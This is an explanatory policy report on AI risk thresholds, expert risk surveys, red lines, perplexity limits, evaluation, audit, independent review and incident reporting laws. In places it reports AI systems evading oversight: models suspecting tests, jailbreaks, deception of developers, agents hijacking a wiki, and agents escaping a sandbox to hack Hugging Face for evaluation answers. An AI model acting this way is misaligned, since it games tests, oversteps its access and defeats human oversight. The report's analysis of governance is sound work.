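A capability threshold concerns only the model. The developer tests whether the model can do a specific task, and the result does not depend on how many people want to misuse it.

A risk threshold limits the danger that people face, given the model, its safeguards and the number of likely attackers. Other industries have used such thresholds for decades. In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed that an industrial accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. That figure applies to a single major industrial activity, and nobody has shown that it suits software used worldwide, but engineers can use it to decide when a risk is too high to proceed.

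A marginal-risk test measures how much risk a model adds beyond what is already available. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and other researchers made the idea prominent in 2024, during a debate over openly released models. They reasoned that restricting a model achieves little if a search engine already gives an attacker the same instructions. SB 53 contains a version of this test, excluding risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form.

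The choice of baseline decides most marginal-risk cases. California's exclusion applies only if the information is available from a source "other than a foundation model", so a company cannot use another's careless release to justify its own. OpenAI's 2025 framework was looser, allowing the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is reasonable from the company's point of view, because its restraint would then protect few people. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the baseline for all of them.

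### A worked example

Suppose an event that would kill 1,000 people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any year, and a new general-purpose model raises that chance to 3 in 10,000. Expected deaths rise from 0.1 to 0.3 a year, so the model adds 0.2, or one death every five years on average.

Those numbers are consistent with two quite different scenarios. In the first, the model helps somebody carry out a chemical attack. In the second, a hospital network uses the model to sort emergency patients, and the system fails during a heatwave. In both scenarios, the model is large enough to fall under both the European and the Californian law.

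| Test | What decides it | Chemical attack | Failed patient sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High-risk" (AI Act) | Whether the use is on the list | No | Yes |
| "Systemic risk" (AI Act) | The model's capability, presumed from training computation | Presumed | Presumed |
| "Catastrophic risk" (SB 53) | Casualties or damage, through listed conduct | Yes, if 3 in 10,000 is "material" | No |
| Capability threshold | Whether the model can do a named dangerous task | Probably crossed | Not crossed |
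| Risk threshold (British industrial figure) | Total chance above 2 in 10,000 | Crossed | Crossed |
| Marginal-risk test | Increase over what is already available | 2 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |

The two legal labels with the most alarming names apply to different columns, although the deaths and probabilities are identical. European legislators wanted to protect people from decisions that institutions make about them, so their list includes emergency patient sorting but not chemistry advice. California's legislators were worried about weapons and about models acting on their own. Neither legislature made a mistake, but a European official and a Californian one discussing "our riskiest systems" would be talking about different products.

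The British figure gives the clearest answer, because the model raises the total from half the limit to one and a half times the limit. The marginal-risk test measures the increase, but somebody still has to decide how much of an increase is acceptable. It can also give strange results when there are several developers. If ten models each add 0.2 in 10,000, each may pass as trivial, yet together they add the same 2 in 10,000. If ten companies have equally dangerous models, the first to release adds the full amount and the other nine add nothing.

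None of the tests in the table includes benefits. If the same model also helped doctors save 50 lives a year, most people would probably accept 0.2 expected deaths, though they might well feel differently if the lives saved were in one country and the deaths in another.

The example also assumes numbers that nobody has. At 3 in 10,000 a year, the event would happen about once in 3,300 years, which is too rare to check the estimate against experience. A developer can, however, measure how much a model increases an attacker's chance of success. The Frontier Model Forum describes a test in which novices attempt a simulated sequence of steps towards a biological attack, some with the model and some without. If 5% succeed without it and 15% with it, the model has roughly tripled their chances. To turn that into a yearly probability, someone would need to know how many people are trying to mount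 such an attack and how often they fail for other reasons, which even intelligence services don't know precisely.

This helps to explain why companies prefer capability thresholds. The preference is convenient, because a company that has never stated an acceptable level of risk can't exceed it. It is also honest, because capability is the part of the risk that companies can observe. A government that wanted a real risk threshold would have to supply the figures on attackers itself and say publicly how many expected deaths it would accept, which most ministers would find uncomfortable.

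### What 272 experts thought

When there are no observed frequencies, the usual substitute is to ask experts. The largest recent attempt is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The 272 participants considered 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025. Each rated the severity only of risks within their own expertise.

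For each risk, participants spread their probability over five levels of harm for the years 2025 to 2030. The top level, catastrophic, meant for example more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to something like democracy on the scale of a whole civilisation. They did this twice. One scenario assumed that governments and organisations would carry on as they were, and the other that they would take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures. These five risks came out as most severe:

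| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

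The order within the table means little, since only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. In the business-as-usual scenario, participants gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic measures, five were still above 10% and none fell below 5%. Three of those five are in the table, and the other two are environmental harm and the combined category of inequality and unemployment.

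A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, a hundred times the British limit for an industrial accident that kills 50. The comparison is partly unfair, because the panel's catastrophes include financial losses of $100 billion, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, that participants may have pictured different routes to the same level of harm, and that the brief description of "pragmatic" measures left each participant to imagine a different set of policies. An earlier forecasting tournament produced figures between 0.01% and 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030, but it counted only events that killed 800 million people. The percentages are too uncertain to serve as a risk threshold, but they are better evidence that specialists from many fields consider the danger far larger than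 other industries accept.

The study also shows how widely definitions of "catastrophic" vary. The panel's threshold for deaths is 20,000 times California's threshold for deaths and injuries. The event in the worked example, which causes 1,000 deaths, would be "severe" on the panel's scale, one level below "catastrophic".

When Saeri and colleagues asked all participants to pick the three risks that worried them most, agreement was weak. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this list but twentieth by severity, so people's worries evidently included something the severity scale didn't capture.

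Participants agreed more readily about responsibility. They rated developers of general-purpose models and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) as highly or primarily responsible for nearly all the risks. They rated users and the affected public as the most vulnerable but at most moderately responsible. They considered the companies that supply computing power and data the least vulnerable and gave them comparatively little responsibility, which seems too lenient because nobody could train a frontier model without these companies' chips and data centres.

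One participant thought governments were even more responsible than companies, because "it ultimately falls on them to protect the public". But the study's definition of responsibility combined the duty to act, the ability to act and how much of the harm an actor causes. A government could score 5 because it ought to act, and a developer could score 5 because it built the model. Each could take the result as a reason to wait for the other to act.

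### Red lines

Some campaigners want governments to ban certain AI uses and behaviours outright, without first calculating their risk. In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and some staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce it. Suggested red lines included mass surveillance, giving AI control over nuclear weapons, and systems that copy themselves without human approval. The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 contained no such red lines.

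The argument for red lines starts with the uncertainty of risk estimates. If nobody can say whether the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, a rule that depends on that number will be useless, but people can still agree that a machine should not decide to launch a nuclear missile. A flat prohibition is also easier to negotiate and explain than a risk threshold, and rival states can recognise a breach without agreeing on a theory of risk. Governments have agreed to such prohibitions before, for instance on biological weapons. If a harm cannot be reversed, the prohibition has to be in place before it happens.

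Some of the proposed lines can be applied without a measurement, contrary to critics' objection that no line can. For example, whether a government has connected an AI system to its launch controls is a question of fact, although the answer may be secret. The AI Act's existing bans, such as the one on social scoring, also concern uses, and courts are accustomed to deciding how someone used something.

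The objection is much stronger against lines about what a model can do. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. Astra is a hard case for that rule because, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI could answer that its safeguards prevent the released product from doing so, but a critic could reply that the scientists wrote "able to" and that safeguards fail. The proposal does not specify whether to test the model with its safeguards on or off, how large a loss is serious, or how many successful attempts in a hundred would count as being able. The same group wanted to forbid AI from "substantially" increasing anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction,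 which is a marginal-risk test without a numerical threshold.

Supporters can fairly say that the 2025 call asked for "operational" lines and left governments to work out the tests. They can also point out that the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, made such weapons disreputable without any verification system. But that precedent is only partly reassuring, because a ban that nobody can check mainly restrains parties already inclined to comply. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme.

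### Perplexity as a common yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and promise not to cross them until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea eight days later and called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ".

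Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each token (a word or piece of a word), assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester takes the probability p that the model gave to each correct token and averages the logarithms:

loss = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives the right token a probability of one quarter every time has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1.

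Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that OpenAI published its own record, in which scores fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Perplexity cannot be below 1, so these must be values of the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Models became able to converse fluently early in the decline. They later reached expert level in cybersecurity and, most recently, produced results on open mathematical problems.

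On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own curve and a reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. First, it covers only pretraining, when a model learns from a mass of text. Reinforcement learning, which later teaches the model to solve problems and write code, does not affect the loss. A Chinese account of the reply, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a general index of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower ability score, 137 against 149, so a cap on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

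Published work supports Kaplan here. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 barely differ on OpenAI's graph, although almost three years separate them. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download and found that, among those of equal perplexity, ability still rose about half as fast as it did at the leading edge of the group (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%). If the same held for the big developers, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, particularly once a cap gave companies a reason to put all their effort into the later stage.

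Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer could, with little effort, deliberately worsen a model's score without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z. An auditor would notice that trick, but might find it hard to distinguish subtler ones from ordinary research, such as changing how the model divides text into tokens or training it to predict several tokens at once.

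The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

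These are good objections to a limit based on perplexity alone, but Pachocki also mentions "other measurements" and, as Larsen and colleagues note, admits that the measure ignores progress outside pretraining and that scores are hard to compare between companies. Larsen and colleagues share most of Kaplan's worries and add that companies under a cap would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so ability could jump when the cap lifted or somebody broke it. They would still adopt the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance, because there is no standard at present and a flawed one can be amended. Bommasani and colleagues called thresholds in general imperfect but necessary, and similarly advised policymakers to be ready to replace the metric as well as the number.

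Two laboratories using the same test text and rules could in principle get comparable perplexity results, which is not true of red lines about capability. But a perplexity limit serves as a capability threshold without specifying any capability, and nobody knows how many expected deaths correspond to a loss of 0.8 or which dangerous abilities will appear at 0.75.

OpenAI and Anthropic agree that developers should pace themselves by a common measure. So far they disagree about which measure to use, and more evidence could narrow that disagreement. Agreeing on a numerical limit would be harder, because any limit would stop some companies before others. The OpenAI proposals leave open where the first limit should be, who would check it, and what would happen to a company that crossed it.

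## Evaluation, audit and assurance

Any limit on AI models, whether legal or voluntary, depends on someone checking the models and the companies that build them. People in the field often use the terms evaluation, red teaming, audit and assurance interchangeably for this work, though the four practices can establish quite different things.

### Four kinds of checking

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. The tester gives the model a set of tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and scores the results. Success proves that the model has an ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because a better-equipped tester might have got the same model to succeed. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models and the risks they pose, gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model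 solved some that every public model METR had evaluated had failed. METR concluded that it couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities without writing harder tasks.

Customers usually connect a model to software, known as a harness, that lets it browse, run programs or send messages. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, argues that a good harness can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A tester who examines the model alone could miss what it can do with a harness.

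A model can pass every test and still fail occasionally after release. Suppose a tester asks a model 300 times for help with a nerve agent, and it refuses every time. If its true chance of helping is p, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which stays above 5% as long as p is below about 1%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the tester can't rule out a failure rate of almost 1%. (As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a run with no failures is 3 divided by the number of attempts.) At a 1% failure rate, a released model that receives 10,000 such requests would help with about 100 of them. This estimate also assumes that real users will ask in the same way the tester did.

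Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, which makes a good result weaker evidence. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes AISI research in which an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Red teamers look for failures in a model by acting as attackers. They usually try to find a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the model's safeguards. At the start of 2025, AISI's red team needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of harmful request. For the newest models a year later it needed seven to ten hours, as Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, told a panel covered in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026). Red teaming can prove that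 a weakness exists but can't rule one out, because another team, or the same team with more time, might find one. The time a team needs is still a useful rough measure of how hard an attack is, since safeguards that hold off a specialist for ten hours will stop most amateurs.

In an audit, a separate party checks whether a company meets a stated standard. The auditor examines the company's records, staff and procedures more than the model. Anthropic, for example, runs filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company left them off for those chats for 11 months, until April 2026. Someone testing the public product during that time would probably have found the filters working, but an auditor who asked where the filters ran, and then checked, could have found the gap.

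An auditor needs a standard to audit against, and AI often lacks one. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about keeping control of their models are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks outsiders should for now act less like auditors and more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk and publishing the evidence they gather.

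Assurance is all the evidence and checking that justify trust in a system. It includes the other three, monitoring after release, and the argument that connects them. One way to set it out is a safety case, a structured argument that OpenAI wants developers to work towards. Assurance can fail even if every piece of evidence is sound, because everyone involved may have overlooked the same danger.

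### Four checks of one claim

In this invented example, a developer announces that "this model is safe to release", and outsiders apply all four methods to the claim.

| Check | What happened | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The model refused all 300 requests for help with a nerve agent | It refuses about 99% or more of requests like these | Other wordings, other dangers, customers' own tools |
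| Red teaming | Five specialists got past the safeguards after nine hours, and the developer fixed the hole | A casual user probably won't get through | Whether there is another hole |
| Audit | The developer kept 23 of its 24 safety promises, but didn't retest the model after the fix | The company mostly follows its own policy | Whether the policy is strict enough |
| Assurance | A reviewer read all the evidence and the developer's argument | The known dangers have safeguards, one of them untested | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

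The auditor's discovery undermines the evaluation. The developer changed the system by fixing the hole, so the 300 refusals came from a version that no customer will use. At most, the evidence supports a claim that is useful but much narrower than "safe", something like "a casual user is unlikely to get help with a nerve agent from this model, provided that the fix works and did not break anything else".

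More testing would not fill the last cell of the table, because the evaluators have no more authority than the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### How British businesses use the terms

The British government commissioned a study of how companies understand this vocabulary. For *AI Assurance Taxonomies*, Houghton and King (2024) surveyed 1,347 business leaders and managers in seven industries. They also interviewed 30 leaders who develop or use AI in recruitment and personnel work, finance, and self-driving vehicles.

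Half of the respondents said that "audit", "assessment" and "assurance" mean different things. People who drew distinctions tended to describe an audit as formal, external and concerned with whether a company complies with principles. They thought of testing as something a company does itself, mostly before release, to see how well a product performs. "Assessment" was vaguer and fell somewhere between the two.

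Familiarity with particular methods varied enormously:

| Method | Share of respondents familiar with it |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 98% |
| Performance testing | 94% |
| Compliance audit | 94% |
| Bias audit | 62% |
| Conformity assessment | 61% |
| Red teaming | 35% |

Respondents knew the terms that businesses used before AI, but they were much less sure of red teaming, which governments and frontier developers rely on heavily. Only 10% preferred "AI assurance", the government's own umbrella term, while 30% preferred "AI governance". An interviewee from a bank described "AI assurance" as "too woolly" and liked "AI risk management", which fitted a department the bank already had.

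The sectors also wanted assurance about different things. Vehicle companies worried about physical safety, while people in finance and recruitment worried about bias and fairness. A recruiter could therefore learn nothing useful from a certificate that a system is "assured", even if it satisfies a carmaker.

These are self-reports, and Houghton and King did not test whether people who recognised a term understood it. The 98% for risk assessment probably includes many who know the phrase from fire safety. The survey also covers ordinary businesses, so it can't show how frontier developers talk, but it reveals a likely misunderstanding between the two groups. Researchers at AISI use "audit" to mean examining a model itself. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, describes auditing models for concerning behaviour before deployment. A compliance officer at a bank who heard that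 a model had "passed an audit" would more likely picture an outside firm working from a rulebook.

Most interviewees supported a translation tool that would define the terms and show how they relate. Some business leaders worried that a method listed in an official tool would come to seem compulsory. Another interviewee, from the vehicle industry, doubted that terminology was the main problem and asked "how much evidence is enough evidence?" A standard for a particular product could answer that question, which is beyond the scope of a glossary.

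The Partnership on AI, the forum that five technology companies founded in 2016, identified a similar gap. At the 2025 Paris summit, it concluded that policymakers had not defined the core functions of AI assurance, according to its *Building Momentum*. It then ran a yearlong project with participants from several sectors. It released the resulting report, *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, in New Delhi in February 2026, along with a second report on assurance. The Partnership also wants standardised monitoring of AI systems in use, with tools that let governments, researchers and communities test and verify the results. The British respondents, by contrast, tended to associate testing with a tool's development.

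Settling these meanings has commercial value. According to government figures that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite, British AI assurance provides 12,500 jobs and is worth more than £1 billion a year, which could rise to nearly £20 billion by 2030 with the right policies. They propose that AISI help set requirements for assurance firms working on critical infrastructure and that the UK Accreditation Service, which vets testing and certification bodies, certify the firms that meet them. British buyers would then know what a certified firm had shown it could do, but the firm would still need a standard to check each AI system against.

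### How the UK institute tests a model before release

AISI exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in about its first two years.

1. The developer agrees to give access and chooses the form. As a rule, the institute reaches the model through a connection to the developer's servers and does not hold a copy. It may get a version without the usual protections, since a tester who wants to know what the model can do doesn't want refusals. In the July 2026 test that led to an incident, Mythos 5 ran with its cyber safeguards disabled, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes.
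2. The two sides settle how long the testers have and what else the developer will share. No British law sets a minimum. METR's terms for the later Mythos 5.1 give an idea of what a developer may offer: METR (2026) had 10 working days with the model and could read its written reasoning. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a member of staff.
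3. The testers run automated tasks in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology, and a red team attacks the safeguards. Much of this runs on Inspect, software that AISI gives away and that several other national institutes also use. After the July incident the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, and it resumed most testing once it had restricted internet access and begun to monitor tests as they run, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).
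4. The institute gives its findings to the developer, which can strengthen the safeguards before launch. Government security specialists also work closely with the testers. The public usually learns less, and often sees only trends across many models.
5. The developer decides whether to release the model. The institute is not a regulator. It doesn't certify models as safe, and it can't delay a launch.

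The obvious criticism is that the developer controls the beginning and the end of this process. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who otherwise admire the institute, argue that after the White House's interruption it can no longer take early access for granted. They want it to do more work that doesn't depend on access, such as supporting British assurance firms and researching ways to verify what AI agents have done. A harsher critic could add that the developer with the most to hide will never invite testers to examine it.

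In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI sets out a plan to work with developers on good practice that might later become formal standards, and says it does not want to "mandate requirements". One reason to prefer voluntary cooperation is that the field moves quickly. Some risks now arise while a company is still developing a model, so a law written around the release date would address them too late. Engineers may also tell a partner things that they would not tell an inspector, and a company's lawyers tend to treat a legal minimum as the most the company should do.

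The case for a voluntary approach is also stronger because the leading developers are American. Britain's main threat would be to keep an untested model off its market. A company could respond by launching there later, which would hurt British customers. A British statute would not have bound the White House in September, though it would have given the companies a legal reason to refuse.

These arguments are a stronger case against Parliament prescribing the tests than against it requiring them. A short law could oblige developers to make each frontier model available for testing for a fixed period before its British launch, and leave the methods to the engineers. Companies that already cooperate would lose little.

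### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models as of 15 July. It gave a "low" rating to the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that act on aims their developer did not intend. In February it had rated the same risk "very low", The Next Web reported.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the section's "low" rating on behalf of METR. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

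Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on eight claims, most of which support one of three arguments. First, the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the skill to do serious damage unnoticed. Second, they are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour, judging by earlier models, tests, and experiments with deliberately flawed training. Third, if a model did misbehave, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm.

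METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because Jurkovic and colleagues thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards, and judged the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

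Examples that Anthropic included in the internal version but left out of the public one led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would have reached the same overall rating but trusted the monitoring too much.

Some invented numbers show why the grounds matter. Suppose that a catastrophe requires a model that is able to cause one, that would try, and that gets past the safeguards. A company and an outside reviewer estimate each probability, given the ones before it:

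| | Company | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The model is able to cause a catastrophe | 10% | 1% |
| It would try | 5% | 20% |
| The safeguards fail | 20% | 50% |
| Total risk | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Total risk for a later model that is certainly able | 1% | 10% |

The company and the outside reviewer give the same estimate for today's model, so a press release could truthfully say that the reviewer had confirmed the company's figure. But their estimates for a sufficiently capable future model differ by a factor of ten. A government that had noted only the agreement would not expect this difference. It would also miss what each party thinks should happen next, because the reviewer's reassurance applies only until models become capable enough, while the company's could last as long as its training and monitoring remain effective.

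METR has reached this sort of qualified agreement more than once. In March, METR (2026) accepted that the risk from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. It admitted that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that isn't available before a release. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk from AI speeding up AI research was also low, but thought the July models might already have crossed the level Anthropic had set as an early warning.

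### Three tests of "independent"

The companies that signed the White House accord promised to work with "independent" auditors or evaluators, so much of the promise's value depends on what "independent" means. An evaluator is independent to the extent that the company it examines cannot influence its findings. Companies can do so through money, access to the models, control over publication, and personal ties. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) addresses some of this influence by excluding evaluators that hold shares in the company or depend on it for money.

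When a developer pays an auditing firm, the contract may guarantee access and define the work clearly, but the developer chose the firm and can choose another next year. Accountants work under the same arrangement, which is tolerated because the law requires listed companies to have audits, sets the standard, forbids auditors to own their clients' shares and lets investors sue. Even with some of these protections in place, Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning $52 million from it in 2000, about half for non-audit work. Far fewer legal protections apply to AI audits, so buyers should treat a favourable opinion from a firm the developer pays with some caution.

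Taxpayers fund AISI, and it gains nothing when a model sells. But it depends on developers for access, and a developer that disliked its findings could decline to share the next model. AISI has published unwelcome results, including an account in August of its own test going wrong, which embarrassed both it and Anthropic. That suggests it isn't timid, but outsiders can't tell whether it has softened other findings to protect its relationships with developers.

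METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the hardest case to assess. According to EconoTimes, six METR employees have worked in Anthropic's offices since October 2026, with company equipment and much the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. METR may publish what it finds, and Anthropic has given up any veto over publication. But Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories and decides what falls into them.

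*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at will. METR discloses that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Anthropic compares its arrangement to resident bank examiners, but examiners have legal powers and a bank can't remove them.

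METR's published work is the best answer to the charge that it is too soft on developers. A captured evaluator would hardly have told the public that Anthropic's evidence was far from adequate. The objection about redaction is harder to answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers, a reasonable concern for a company that thinks the whole industry is moving too fast. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they have to trust METR's interpretation of the missing evidence, and Cotra argues that outsiders should be able to judge evaluators by their evidence.

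METR does not depend on Anthropic for money and, judging by its record, reaches its own conclusions, but it depends on the company for access and partly for what it can publish. A contract or law that calls for an "independent" evaluator would be clearer if it specified who pays the evaluator, who can end its access and who can delete its findings. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

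## What counts as an incident

Evaluators try to find problems before a model is released. Governments learn about later problems, and about tests that go wrong, mainly from incident reports. If an event falls outside the legal definition of an incident, the company involved usually decides whether to disclose it.

### The definitions

In May 2024, the OECD defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of labour or intellectual property law, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of those harms. For example, a chatbot's recommendation of a dangerous drug dose is a hazard if a pharmacist catches the error and an incident if the patient falls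 ill.

The EU's AI Act requires reports only of "serious incidents". These are events that lead to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The duty to report falls on companies that supply high-risk systems and on developers of models with systemic risk. For high-risk systems, it will have little practical effect until the rules for those systems start to apply in December 2027. Developers of models with systemic risk report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that the office can now enforce these developers' duties.

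California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident", which covers four situations:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk, as the statute defines it, materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

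Only the last of these can apply when nobody has suffered any harm.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows California's SB 53. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The bill legislators first passed was broader and would have covered a model acting without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the definitions into line with California's.

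| Text | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, incident | Actual harm | None | None |
| OECD, hazard | Plausible harm | None | None |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or other serious harm on the Act's list | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market regulator |
| AI Act, systemic-risk models | The same list | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | AI Office |
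| SB 53 | Injury, catastrophe, or deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services; for urgent cases, the police or another public safety body |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as SB 53 | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

CalMatters (2025) reports that nobody can use a records request to obtain the incident reports that companies file in California. The Office of Emergency Services shares the reports with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed, and will start publishing summaries in 2027.

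Companies sometimes report more than the definitions seem to require. In September 2026, OpenAI filed a report with the Commission about agents that had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and written roughly 18,000 posts there. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody has explained which obligation the company was meeting.

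### A successful attack that California did not count

SB 53 faced its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers to an internal hacking evaluation they were taking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

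At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. KQED likewise understood the law to exclude safety evaluations of this kind. But the exclusion appears only in the clause on deception and covers only tests designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking.

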